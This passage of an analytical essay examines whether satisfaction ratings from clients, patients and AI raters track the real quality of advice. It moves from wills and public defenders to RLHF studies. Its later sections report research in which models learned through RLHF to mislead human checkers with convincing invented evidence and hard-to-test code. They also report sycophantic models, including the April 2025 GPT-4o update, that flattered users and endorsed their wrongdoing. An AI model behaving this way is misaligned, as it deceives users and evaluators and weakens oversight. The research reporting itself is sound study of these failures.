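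About one in four of all the wills failed. Some accounts give one in five instead, probably because they leave out self-completed wills, which failed considerably more often than the rest. Solicitors and will-writing companies had similar failure rates. A few wills were legally invalid, but more often the will didn't meet the client's needs, for example because it left out part of the estate or contradicted itself. The harm would have ranged from almost nothing to a beneficiary losing an entire inheritance.

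In a separate survey of 500 people who had bought a will in the past year, 79% rated its quality at least 8 out of 10, and 86% said they fully understood it when they received it. Understanding the will wouldn't help them notice if something was missing from it.

The 79% satisfaction rate and the one-in-four failure rate conflict less than they seem to. If the 500 buyers' wills were as good on average as the ones the assessors graded, as few as 4% of buyers could have been satisfied with a failed will (79 + 25 − 100 = 4). If satisfaction were unrelated to quality, the figure would be about 20%. The true figure is probably nearer 20% than 4%, because most of these buyers had no way to recognise the faults, but nobody assessed the 500 buyers' own wills, so this can't be confirmed from the survey.

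As in the legal aid study, the groups ranked in the same order on average satisfaction as on assessed quality. Of solicitors' customers, 84% were satisfied, compared with 71% of people who completed the will themselves. Assessors gave solicitors' wills an average of 3.28 out of 5, self-completed paper wills 2.67 and online ones 2.46. Customers of solicitors and of will-writing companies didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the service, and their wills were of similar quality.

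But people who write their own wills know that no lawyer has checked them, and they often chose this method because it was cheap. They could give a lower score for those reasons without having found a mistake. If so, satisfaction would be useful for comparing methods of making a will, but it would barely help distinguish good wills from bad ones written by the same solicitor.

### Public defenders in Edinburgh

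Researchers in Scotland compared clients' opinions with the results of less serious criminal cases, which courts hear without a jury. Their evaluation, *The public defence solicitors office* (2001), examined an Edinburgh office whose salaried lawyers defended people who would otherwise have used a private solicitor paid by legal aid.

Goriely (2003), in *Evaluating the Scottish Public Defence Solicitors' Office*, found that public defenders resolved cases earlier and that their clients were more likely to plead guilty at preliminary hearings. Sherr adds that this led to more convictions. For about 7% of the public defenders' clients, the prosecution might have dropped the case if the client had held out. Tata, Goriely and colleagues, in *Does mode of delivery make a difference to criminal case outcomes*, compared public defenders with other lawyers on similar cases, so the difference is unlikely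 to be due only to one group having easier clients.

Clients rated the private solicitors higher for doing a good job, having enough time, keeping them informed and standing up for their rights. On average, clients gave better ratings to the lawyers whose clients had fewer convictions.

This agreement is weaker support for client ratings than it looks, because the clients of the public office fell into two groups. Some had chosen it, while the pilot scheme had directed others there and didn't let them use a solicitor of their own. The directed clients gave the lowest ratings on nearly everything. Volunteers at the same office rated it only slightly below private solicitors. So much of the gap probably reflects resentment at having no choice, not a judgment of the lawyers' work. (Private clients were, however, the most likely to think their lawyer was too friendly with the other side.)

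A conviction does not prove that the lawyer gave bad advice. A client facing strong evidence might do well to plead guilty early, and whether the lawyer was right to recommend it depends on the evidence in that case.

Sherr reports that clients judged their lawyers on more than the result. They considered whether the lawyer treated them as a person, gave firm advice, spoke confidently in court and had mastered the details of their case. Defendants can judge a solicitor's grasp of the facts because they know what happened on the night of the arrest, but this does not help them judge the solicitor's grasp of the law. A client could confirm that a lawyer had the story straight and still not know whether the prosecution was about to give up.

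In the contracting study, client satisfaction was also related to both process and result. Sherr reports that 82% of clients who gained money rated the service excellent or very good, compared with 71% of those who didn't. But when the researchers considered all the factors together, having the same adviser throughout had the largest effect on satisfaction. Clients can easily notice a change of adviser, and it may also harm the legal work if the new adviser misses something in the file. Client dissatisfaction could therefore be a useful warning sign, even though it doesn't directly measure competence.

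### Patients' ratings of their doctors

Medicine has better records of treatment and outcomes than law does, and medical researchers have compared individual patients' ratings with the quality of their own care. In *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care*, Chang and colleagues (2006) used medical records and interviews to check whether 236 frail older Americans had received the recommended care for their conditions. Overall ratings were higher among patients who said their doctors communicated well, but not significantly higher among those who had received technically better care.

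This comparison, which the legal aid averages can't provide, found no link between ratings and quality. But it is one study of a few hundred older people, and a sample that size could miss a weak link.

The wider literature is more favourable. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A Systematic Review of Evidence on the Links between Patient Experience and Clinical Safety and Effectiveness* and found that better patient experience was mostly associated with safer and more effective care. It was also associated with patients taking their medicine as prescribed and attending screening.

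The two findings are compatible. Patient experience covers specific things that patients can report accurately, such as whether the doctor explained the treatment, while Chang and colleagues tested a single overall rating. Some of the studies in the review also compare whole hospitals, where well-run wards could produce both kinder nurses and fewer infections. Part of the benefit may also come from communication, since a patient who understands why a drug matters is more likely to keep taking it.

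Good communication can therefore improve results without helping anyone spot a mistake. A patient who takes the wrong drug as directed because the doctor explained it well is worse off than one who forgets to take it. For advice-giving models, the medical evidence supports asking users whether they understood an answer and what they did next. It gives much less reason to treat their overall rating as a measure of whether the answer was correct.

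## What human raters reward in model answers

Raters may prefer a wrong answer because they like its manner, because they missed the error, or because they noticed the error and didn't mind much. In the worked example about the tribunal deadline, the wrong answer got about 61% of the votes when it had a manner advantage of 1 unit, 20% of raters noticed the error, and the penalty for a noticed error was 3 units.

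The vote share alone can't show which reason matters most. The wrong answer would also get 61% if no rater noticed the error and its manner was worth only 0.44 units, or if every rater noticed the error but marked it down by only 0.56 units. Expert raters would help if lay raters are missing errors, but if raters notice errors and penalize them too lightly, a developer would need to score accuracy separately, whoever does the rating.

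Researchers began to distinguish between these explanations in 2023. The models they used are long out of date, but the studies are mostly about the raters, who have changed less. If anything, errors in newer models' answers are probably harder to spot.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had different groups of people judge the same texts. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request, and was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The first experiment covered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models.

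The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual mistakes lowered it much less, perhaps because the people scoring quality missed or forgave them. The people who checked for errors also scored quality, and their scores matched the errors more closely in almost every category. This suggests that people give errors more weight once they have looked for them.

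A rater's general impression could also have influenced both marks, as it may have done in Hill's survey of attorneys' clients. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this when they showed raters answers to completely different questions. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though being off topic does not make a statement less true.

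In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Ordinary raters checked 1,500 new answers for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of about 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Raters reported an error | Researchers found an error | Raters' rate as a share of researchers' |
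|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If the researchers' sample was typical, the raters caught at most the share of flawed answers shown in the last column. One person may notice more than this figure suggests, because each verdict combined about four raters. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, and they acknowledge that their own marking wasn't strictly unbiased.

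Of the early studies, this one best separates errors that raters missed from errors they noticed but forgave. Raters only had to say whether an answer contained a factual error, so a rater who saw one and didn't mind would still have reported it. They were less likely to report an error when the answer had an assertive tone. The simple model treated the detection rate and the manner advantage as separate, but in this study the assertive tone also lowered the detection rate.

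The evidence that raters liked confidence for its own sake is weaker. Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which caused the other. Instructing the models to be cautious also raised their refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters had good reason to mark refusals down.

### What 15,000 choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, started from choices that raters had already made. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of preference data that the AI company Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. The researchers then fitted this formula:

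P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters in effect gave to that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference between the answers split by feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

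Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers also won more votes. No single feature had a large effect. The biggest raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, or 0.24 units, which is a quarter of the manner advantage in the worked example. But four features of that size could together add about 1 unit. The statistical method also pulls each weight towards zero, so the true effects may be somewhat larger.

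This analysis can't separate errors that raters missed from errors they forgave, because nobody checked the answers independently. GPT-4 judged which answers were more truthful, and any errors it failed to detect would make truthfulness seem less important to raters than it was.

Agreeing with a user is also often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the Anthropic data and two other datasets, using a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, so raters who seemed to reward flattery were in some cases rewarding correct answers.

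Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer supporting the misconception and an answer correcting it and explaining why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair without using the internet. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

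That pattern fits raters missing the errors better than it fits raters forgiving them. If raters had recognised the mistakes and chosen the false answers anyway, how hard the mistakes were to recognise shouldn't have mattered much. This isn't conclusive, because harder misconceptions might also seem less serious. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by generating 4,096 candidates for each false answer and using a reward model to pick the best.

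They also scored the answers with the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences. This time they included a bare correction with no explanation. The reward model scored the persuasive false answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the false answer below a correction with an explanation, and even on the hardest misconceptions the false answer won only 45% of the time. Correct advice therefore fared much worse when it was curt than when it was explained. But an explanation is also useful in itself, so the difference isn't purely a matter of manner.

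### Rankings with length and formatting held fixed

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to rank models from these votes. In 2024, users wondered why a small model, GPT-4o-mini, ranked so high. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, examined whether the style of the answers could explain it and published the results in *Does style matter?* (2024).

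The method, called style control, adds terms for style to the ranking formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄))

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ weights are how much the votes respond to them. Each difference is relative to the total. An answer of 520 tokens (word fragments) compared with one of 500 gives a length difference of 20/1,020, or 0.02, before rescaling, while 40 tokens compared with 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33.

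Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer has about a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. That effect is about the same size as that of the strongest single feature in the Anthropic data. The table shows how some models' ranks, which can be shared, changed on all prompts and on a set of hard ones.

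| Model | All prompts: before | After | Hard prompts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The leading model kept its place, while the two small models fell a long way. The small models may have been better at presentation than at content. But Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary from the time, gives refusals as a second reason. Its author read comparisons between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control doesn't adjust for refusals, which Hosking and colleagues' raters punished most.

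Style control can show that votes correlate with length, but not why. Readers may like longer answers for their length, be less likely to notice errors in them, or get more useful information from them. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. LMSYS points out that length and quality may go together, for example when an answer sets out its reasoning step by step. Controlling for length could then underrate a model whose longer answers are better.

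Length and bold text also differ from what clients mean when they call a lawyer kind. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. A positive tone is closer to warmth, but measuring it has the same weakness, because answers that sound positive may also be better in other ways.

In more recent votes, people also favored longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons on the data company's own chat platform. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Adjusting the rankings for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

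Scale AI's users, 89% of whom held a college degree, also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. If so, they reasoned much like the medical negligence claimants who took a tall pile of paperwork as proof of hard work.

### Lay people and experts on the same answers

Having lay people and experts rate the same answers is a more direct way to find out what lay raters miss. Most studies that do this are medical, and several are very small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to patients' questions. The lay people rated all three models favourably and barely distinguished between them.

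How far physicians and lay people agreed depended on the model. Lay people tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians thought them more accurate, but tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians thought them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, either pattern could be due to chance. The physicians also flagged almost no invented facts, so the study provides little evidence about whether lay people would notice a serious error.

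In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a concerning bias in how the evaluators treated factual errors. Researchers who plant errors know what there is to find, but they cannot tell from that alone whether a rater missed an error or forgave it.

Lay readers' preferences can differ from expert standards even when readers aren't favouring warmer answers. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), lay readers consistently preferred fact-checks written by language models to those written by people, although the models' texts scored lower on measures experts use to judge health communication, such as persuasion and appeals to moral and social values. Readers seem to have liked the clear structure and neutral tone of the models'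 texts.

Experts and lay people can disagree even about a reply's manner, which lay people supposedly judge well. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. Only one of several crowdworkers had to think so, but no two experts ever disagreed in that way. Who was right is debatable, since comforting the recipient is part of the purpose of such a reply.

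In law, most of the evidence concerns whether people look for errors at all. *Law at Your Fingertips* (2026) reports interviews in China with people who get legal information from video platforms. Most of the lay people had never noticed a problem with the quality of the information, and they were less aware than legally trained people of the need to check it. These were recollections about videos, so they don't show how often people detect errors in a model's answers.

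Stanford Justice Innovation's *Interviewing Legal Experts on the Quality of AI Answers* comes closer. It describes a game in which legal aid attorneys, court staff and hotline operators choose between two AI answers to a tenant's question while thinking aloud. Their comments will often reveal whether they saw an error and how much they minded it. Tenants could play the same game with the same answers, and comparing their recordings with the experts' would address all three explanations.

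### How far experts agree with each other

A gap between lay people and experts means less if experts disagree just as much among themselves. Scale Labs, part of the same company as the Showdown platform, measured how often experts agree on a benchmark of 500 legal and 600 financial tasks. Each task has a rubric, with a median of 16 or 17 criteria. When two experts judged whether an answer met a criterion, they gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time.

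Suppose every criterion has a correct verdict and each of two experts gets it right with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.796, which gives a ≈ 0.88. On these assumptions, each expert is wrong on about one criterion in eight. A lay rater who agreed with an expert on 75% of criteria would be almost as close to that expert as a second expert is.

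Experts may agree less on a whole answer, because they also have to decide how much each strength and weakness matters. The American law professors who marked essays without a scoring guide, for instance, agreed only moderately. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that such disagreement can reflect real differences in how experts interpret a task, and that researchers shouldn't simply average it away. Two employment lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the dismissed worker should settle, but they would be much less likely to disagree about the filing deadline, so deadlines are a better test of what lay raters miss.

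### Expert leaderboards

Arena also ranks models using only the hardest prompts from expert users, and the results are very different for some models. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* uses data from December 2025, with style control applied. In the general ranking, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly even, at 1465 and 1460. In the expert ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 1545 to 1440, a gap that on the usual scale means winning about 65% of comparisons.

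British participants were more willing to act on legal advice from GPT-4o than from lawyers, but versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than overall. The lower scores suggest that GPT-4o appealed more to the general public than to specialists, though they don't show that the participants were wrong.

The two rankings differ in their questions as well as their voters, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. A hard question may expose weaknesses that any reader would see. The site's separate rankings by occupation have the same problem. They use prompts associated with a profession (Arena, 2026), so they don't show how lawyers would vote on a tenant's question.

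In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) classified voters by the latest job title on their résumés. Across 108,176 comparisons on Scale's platform, knowing a voter's profession improved predictions of which model they would prefer, even after the researchers controlled for topic. This shows that preferences differ by profession, but not by how much. In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models noticeably higher than other people did. Engineers also ask different coding questions, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of expertise.

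Gu and colleagues also found that legal professionals wrote only 3.7% of the prompts about law and policy on the platform. If the people who vote on legal answers are a similar mix, almost all of them are laypeople. If lawyers notice 95% of legal errors and everyone else notices 20%, as in the earlier example, the average detection rate for this mix would be about 23%, well below the break-even rate of 38%.

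Experts apparently respond to style too. *MedArena* (2026) collected clinicians' votes on models' answers to medical questions. Bold text and lists predicted which answers the clinicians preferred. The preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804, but length was no longer a significant predictor after controlling for other factors. Controlling for style hardly changed the models' scores, and the correlation between the adjusted and unadjusted scores was 0.96.

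### Correctness in the votes and clarity in the advice

Raters also reward correctness, not only manner. Truthful answers won more votes in the Anthropic data, other things being equal, and the crowdworkers who judged misconceptions usually chose the correction even though they couldn't look anything up. The leading Chatbot Arena model stayed in first place when style was held fixed.

Voters can also reject both answers. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, reports that when two of the top 25 models were compared, the rate at which voters marked both answers as bad fell from 17–20% before reasoning models arrived to about 9% in the latest data. On expert prompts, models improved less in law, medicine and finance than in subjects like mathematics. Gostev suggests that developers may have focused less on those fields, though users may also have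 begun asking harder questions. The measure covers only failures that voters notice, so an answer with a plausible but wrong deadline would not count.

Much of what researchers call style is also part of good advice. Stanford Justice Innovation's *Presentation Criteria* for answers to legal questions include plain language, an uncluttered layout, empathy and encouragement to act. A heading that reads "Contact Acas by 27 December" might save a worker's claim, but style control would adjust for it as formatting.

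Correct advice is of little use to someone who can't follow it. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports that patients gave physicians' written answers an average of only 2.1 for comprehension and 2.5 for trust. Experts scored the same answers 5.0 for accuracy, style and precision, but with no variation at all, so 5.0 was probably a fixed reference point rather than a finding about accuracy. The patients' low comprehension scores are still a reason to care about how advice is presented.

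### The size of the effect in legal advice

For legal advice, researchers have measured some aspects of manner but not warmth. Salinas and colleagues found that law professors preferred longer answers, and the effect works out at about 0.64 units per standard deviation. That is more than twice the weight of length on Chatbot Arena, so expertise doesn't necessarily reduce this preference, although the two analyses define length differently.

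*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how easily manner and legal content get mixed together. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three quality levels, setting six characteristics all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". This is a sensible way to test whether evaluators can recognise better work, but because all six characteristics change together, the evaluators' choices can't show which of them mattered.

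None of these studies measures how often lay raters notice errors in a model's legal advice, either. The best substitute is Hosking and colleagues' data on everyday texts, where raters reported errors at 9%, 21% or 57% of the true rate, depending on the answer's tone. The table applies those figures to the deadline case, where a noticed error still counts 3 units against an answer. It shows the share of raters who would choose the wrong answer if its manner gave it an advantage of 0.24 units (one strong feature) or 1 unit (about four).

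| Manner advantage of the wrong answer | 9% notice the error | 21% notice | 57% notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 51% | 45% | 27% |
| 1 | 68% | 60% | 38% |

At a detection rate of 21%, raters would favour the correct answer if the manner advantage is small and the wrong one if it is large. Existing studies don't show which is closer to the truth for legal advice, and they provide even less evidence on how much raters penalise the errors they notice. If raters who notice the March date mark the answer down by only 1 unit, a manner advantage of 1 would cancel the penalty, and even a panel that caught every error would be evenly split.

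## What happens when models are trained to please users

If raters prefer agreeable answers and miss errors in confident ones, training makes agreeable, confident answers more common. It can also lower the share of errors that raters catch, because it changes the answers they have to check.

### Errors that became harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward based on human judgments. They chose two tasks with known right answers.

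In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

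The researchers trained one reading model against a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another against one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose simple tests because a pilot had shown that raters mostly relied on them.

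| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

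The last row shows 100% minus the detection rate for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward, raters caught 59% of these wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. If the same drop happened in the deadline case, with a manner advantage of 1 unit and a penalty of 3, the wrong answer's share of the votes would rise from 37% to 52%. Training on ratings could therefore push a detection rate that started well above the break-even level of 38% below it.

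Raters tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs. The students spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a rater wrote. In the reading task, both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models' inventions were more convincing and in one case included precise statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The trained models also contradicted themselves less. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the flaw in its argument.

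When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose, and the models misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests the problem was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Ordinary over-optimisation against a reward model may also explain some of the effect, but it often produces answers that people can see are bad, whereas these answers fooled people too.

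### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The company finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In the first of two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

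The second, OpenAI's more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an updated model that not only flattered people but validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

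Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its standard test questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

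The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, a more agreeable model will do better in both training and the trial. A law firm would make the same mistake if it paid its solicitors according to client satisfaction and then used a satisfaction survey to check whether the scheme had harmed their advice.

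OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no figures separating the effects of the different changes. For example, the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

User feedback also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored it along with other signals after the release, and within two days it was clear that something was wrong. But many users who can recognize flattery would not have noticed a wrong filing date.

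OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some volunteers try new models early. It had said in its first account that it would put more weight on long-term satisfaction.

### What people reward in personal advice

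Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how people respond when a model takes their side. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also took the poster's side 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

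They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people online had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to either endorse or criticise their actions.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality. They also trusted the endorsing model more in the experiments that measured trust. After being told they were right, they were 25–62% more convinced of it and 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The smallest of these effects came from the real conflicts, which are closest to ordinary use. In messages to the other person, 50% of people who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of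 those who had received criticism.

One of the experiments also varied whether the reply's style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This is essentially Feldman and Wilson's design, with agreement in place of legal competence. The warm style had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality, how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. With 804 participants, the experiment should have detected any effect much larger than 0.2 standard deviations, so a warm style on its own probably mattered little.

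This matters in the deadline case because the kind adviser's answer is both sympathetic and good news. It gives the worker until March, and she might have feared she had only until December. If people respond to legal advice as they did to these replies, the welcome date could win more votes than the sympathy. A developer who removed the sympathy but left a bias towards welcome answers would then fix only the smaller problem.

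Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. Without one, the differences might come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people the model endorsed may have been in the right.

### Training for warmth alone

Even if a warm tone adds little to ratings, developers may want it for its own sake, and training a model to be warm could affect its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this without using any ratings. (The title is more cautious than that of their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).)

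The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. They then trained five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the new replies. They compared the original and warm versions of each model on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

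The warm versions made more errors on all four kinds of question. The largest increase was 8.6 percentage points, on the medical questions. The researchers also tested the questions with added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling or a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
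| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The averages in the table are mostly below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, so that range must reflect particular models and conditions. Agreeing with users also seems to be only part of the problem, since the warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher even when the user had expressed no belief to agree with.

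Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed roughly the same or improved. Instructing models to be warm, with no extra training, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

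It is unclear why warmth would have this effect. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so a model that learns from human writing may associate warmth with avoiding contradiction. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that earlier training on human ratings may have taught the models to put warmth before correctness. In that case, the study's own training would have strengthened a habit that raters had already encouraged.

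### Whether warmth was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage came from the training conversations. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and, as a control that the earlier study lacked, trained on the original replies without changing their tone. They also had GPT-4o write warm answers for a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled their test questions. In another version of this smaller dataset, the tone depended on the subject, so legal answers were direct and only emotional support was warm.

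Both teams used the same tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those tests, calculated from Shi and colleagues' results for three models.

| Training data | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations, original tone | −6.3 |
| ChatGPT conversations, warm tone | −5.9 |
| Examples resembling the tests, warm tone | −0.6 |
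| Examples resembling the tests, tone chosen by subject | −1.9 |

Training on the original replies did as much harm as training on the warm ones, while warm training on more relevant examples did almost no harm. This is the best evidence so far that developers can make a model warmer without making it less accurate. The models given warm training on the relevant examples did become warmer, scoring highest for empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons.

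However, the same warm training lowered the models' scores on a test of honesty by an average of 15 points. The test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Choosing the tone by subject instead led to an average gain of 2 points, although two of the three models still got slightly worse. The study also can't show whether warmth increases sycophancy, because the models gave non-sycophantic answers only 4–6% of the time before any training, which left little room for them to get worse.

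The two teams' controls seem to conflict, since Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training did no harm and Shi and colleagues' neutral training did a lot. This may be because Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control on models with at least 32 billion parameters, whereas Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion and trained on ten times as many conversations. Small models may forget more when they train on unrelated material. If so, Shi and colleagues' objection is strongest for small models, and warmth may still have reduced the larger models' accuracy.

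Shi and colleagues also ran one small reinforcement learning experiment with a reward mainly for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. A single run proves little, but this one is closer to training on what users enjoy than the other warmth experiments are. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another fine-tuning method, which made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on a general knowledge test.

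### Sycophancy before any ratings

Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

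They measured how firmly a model held its answer by the gap between its probability and that of the option the user suggested:

gap = ln(probability of the model's answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer)

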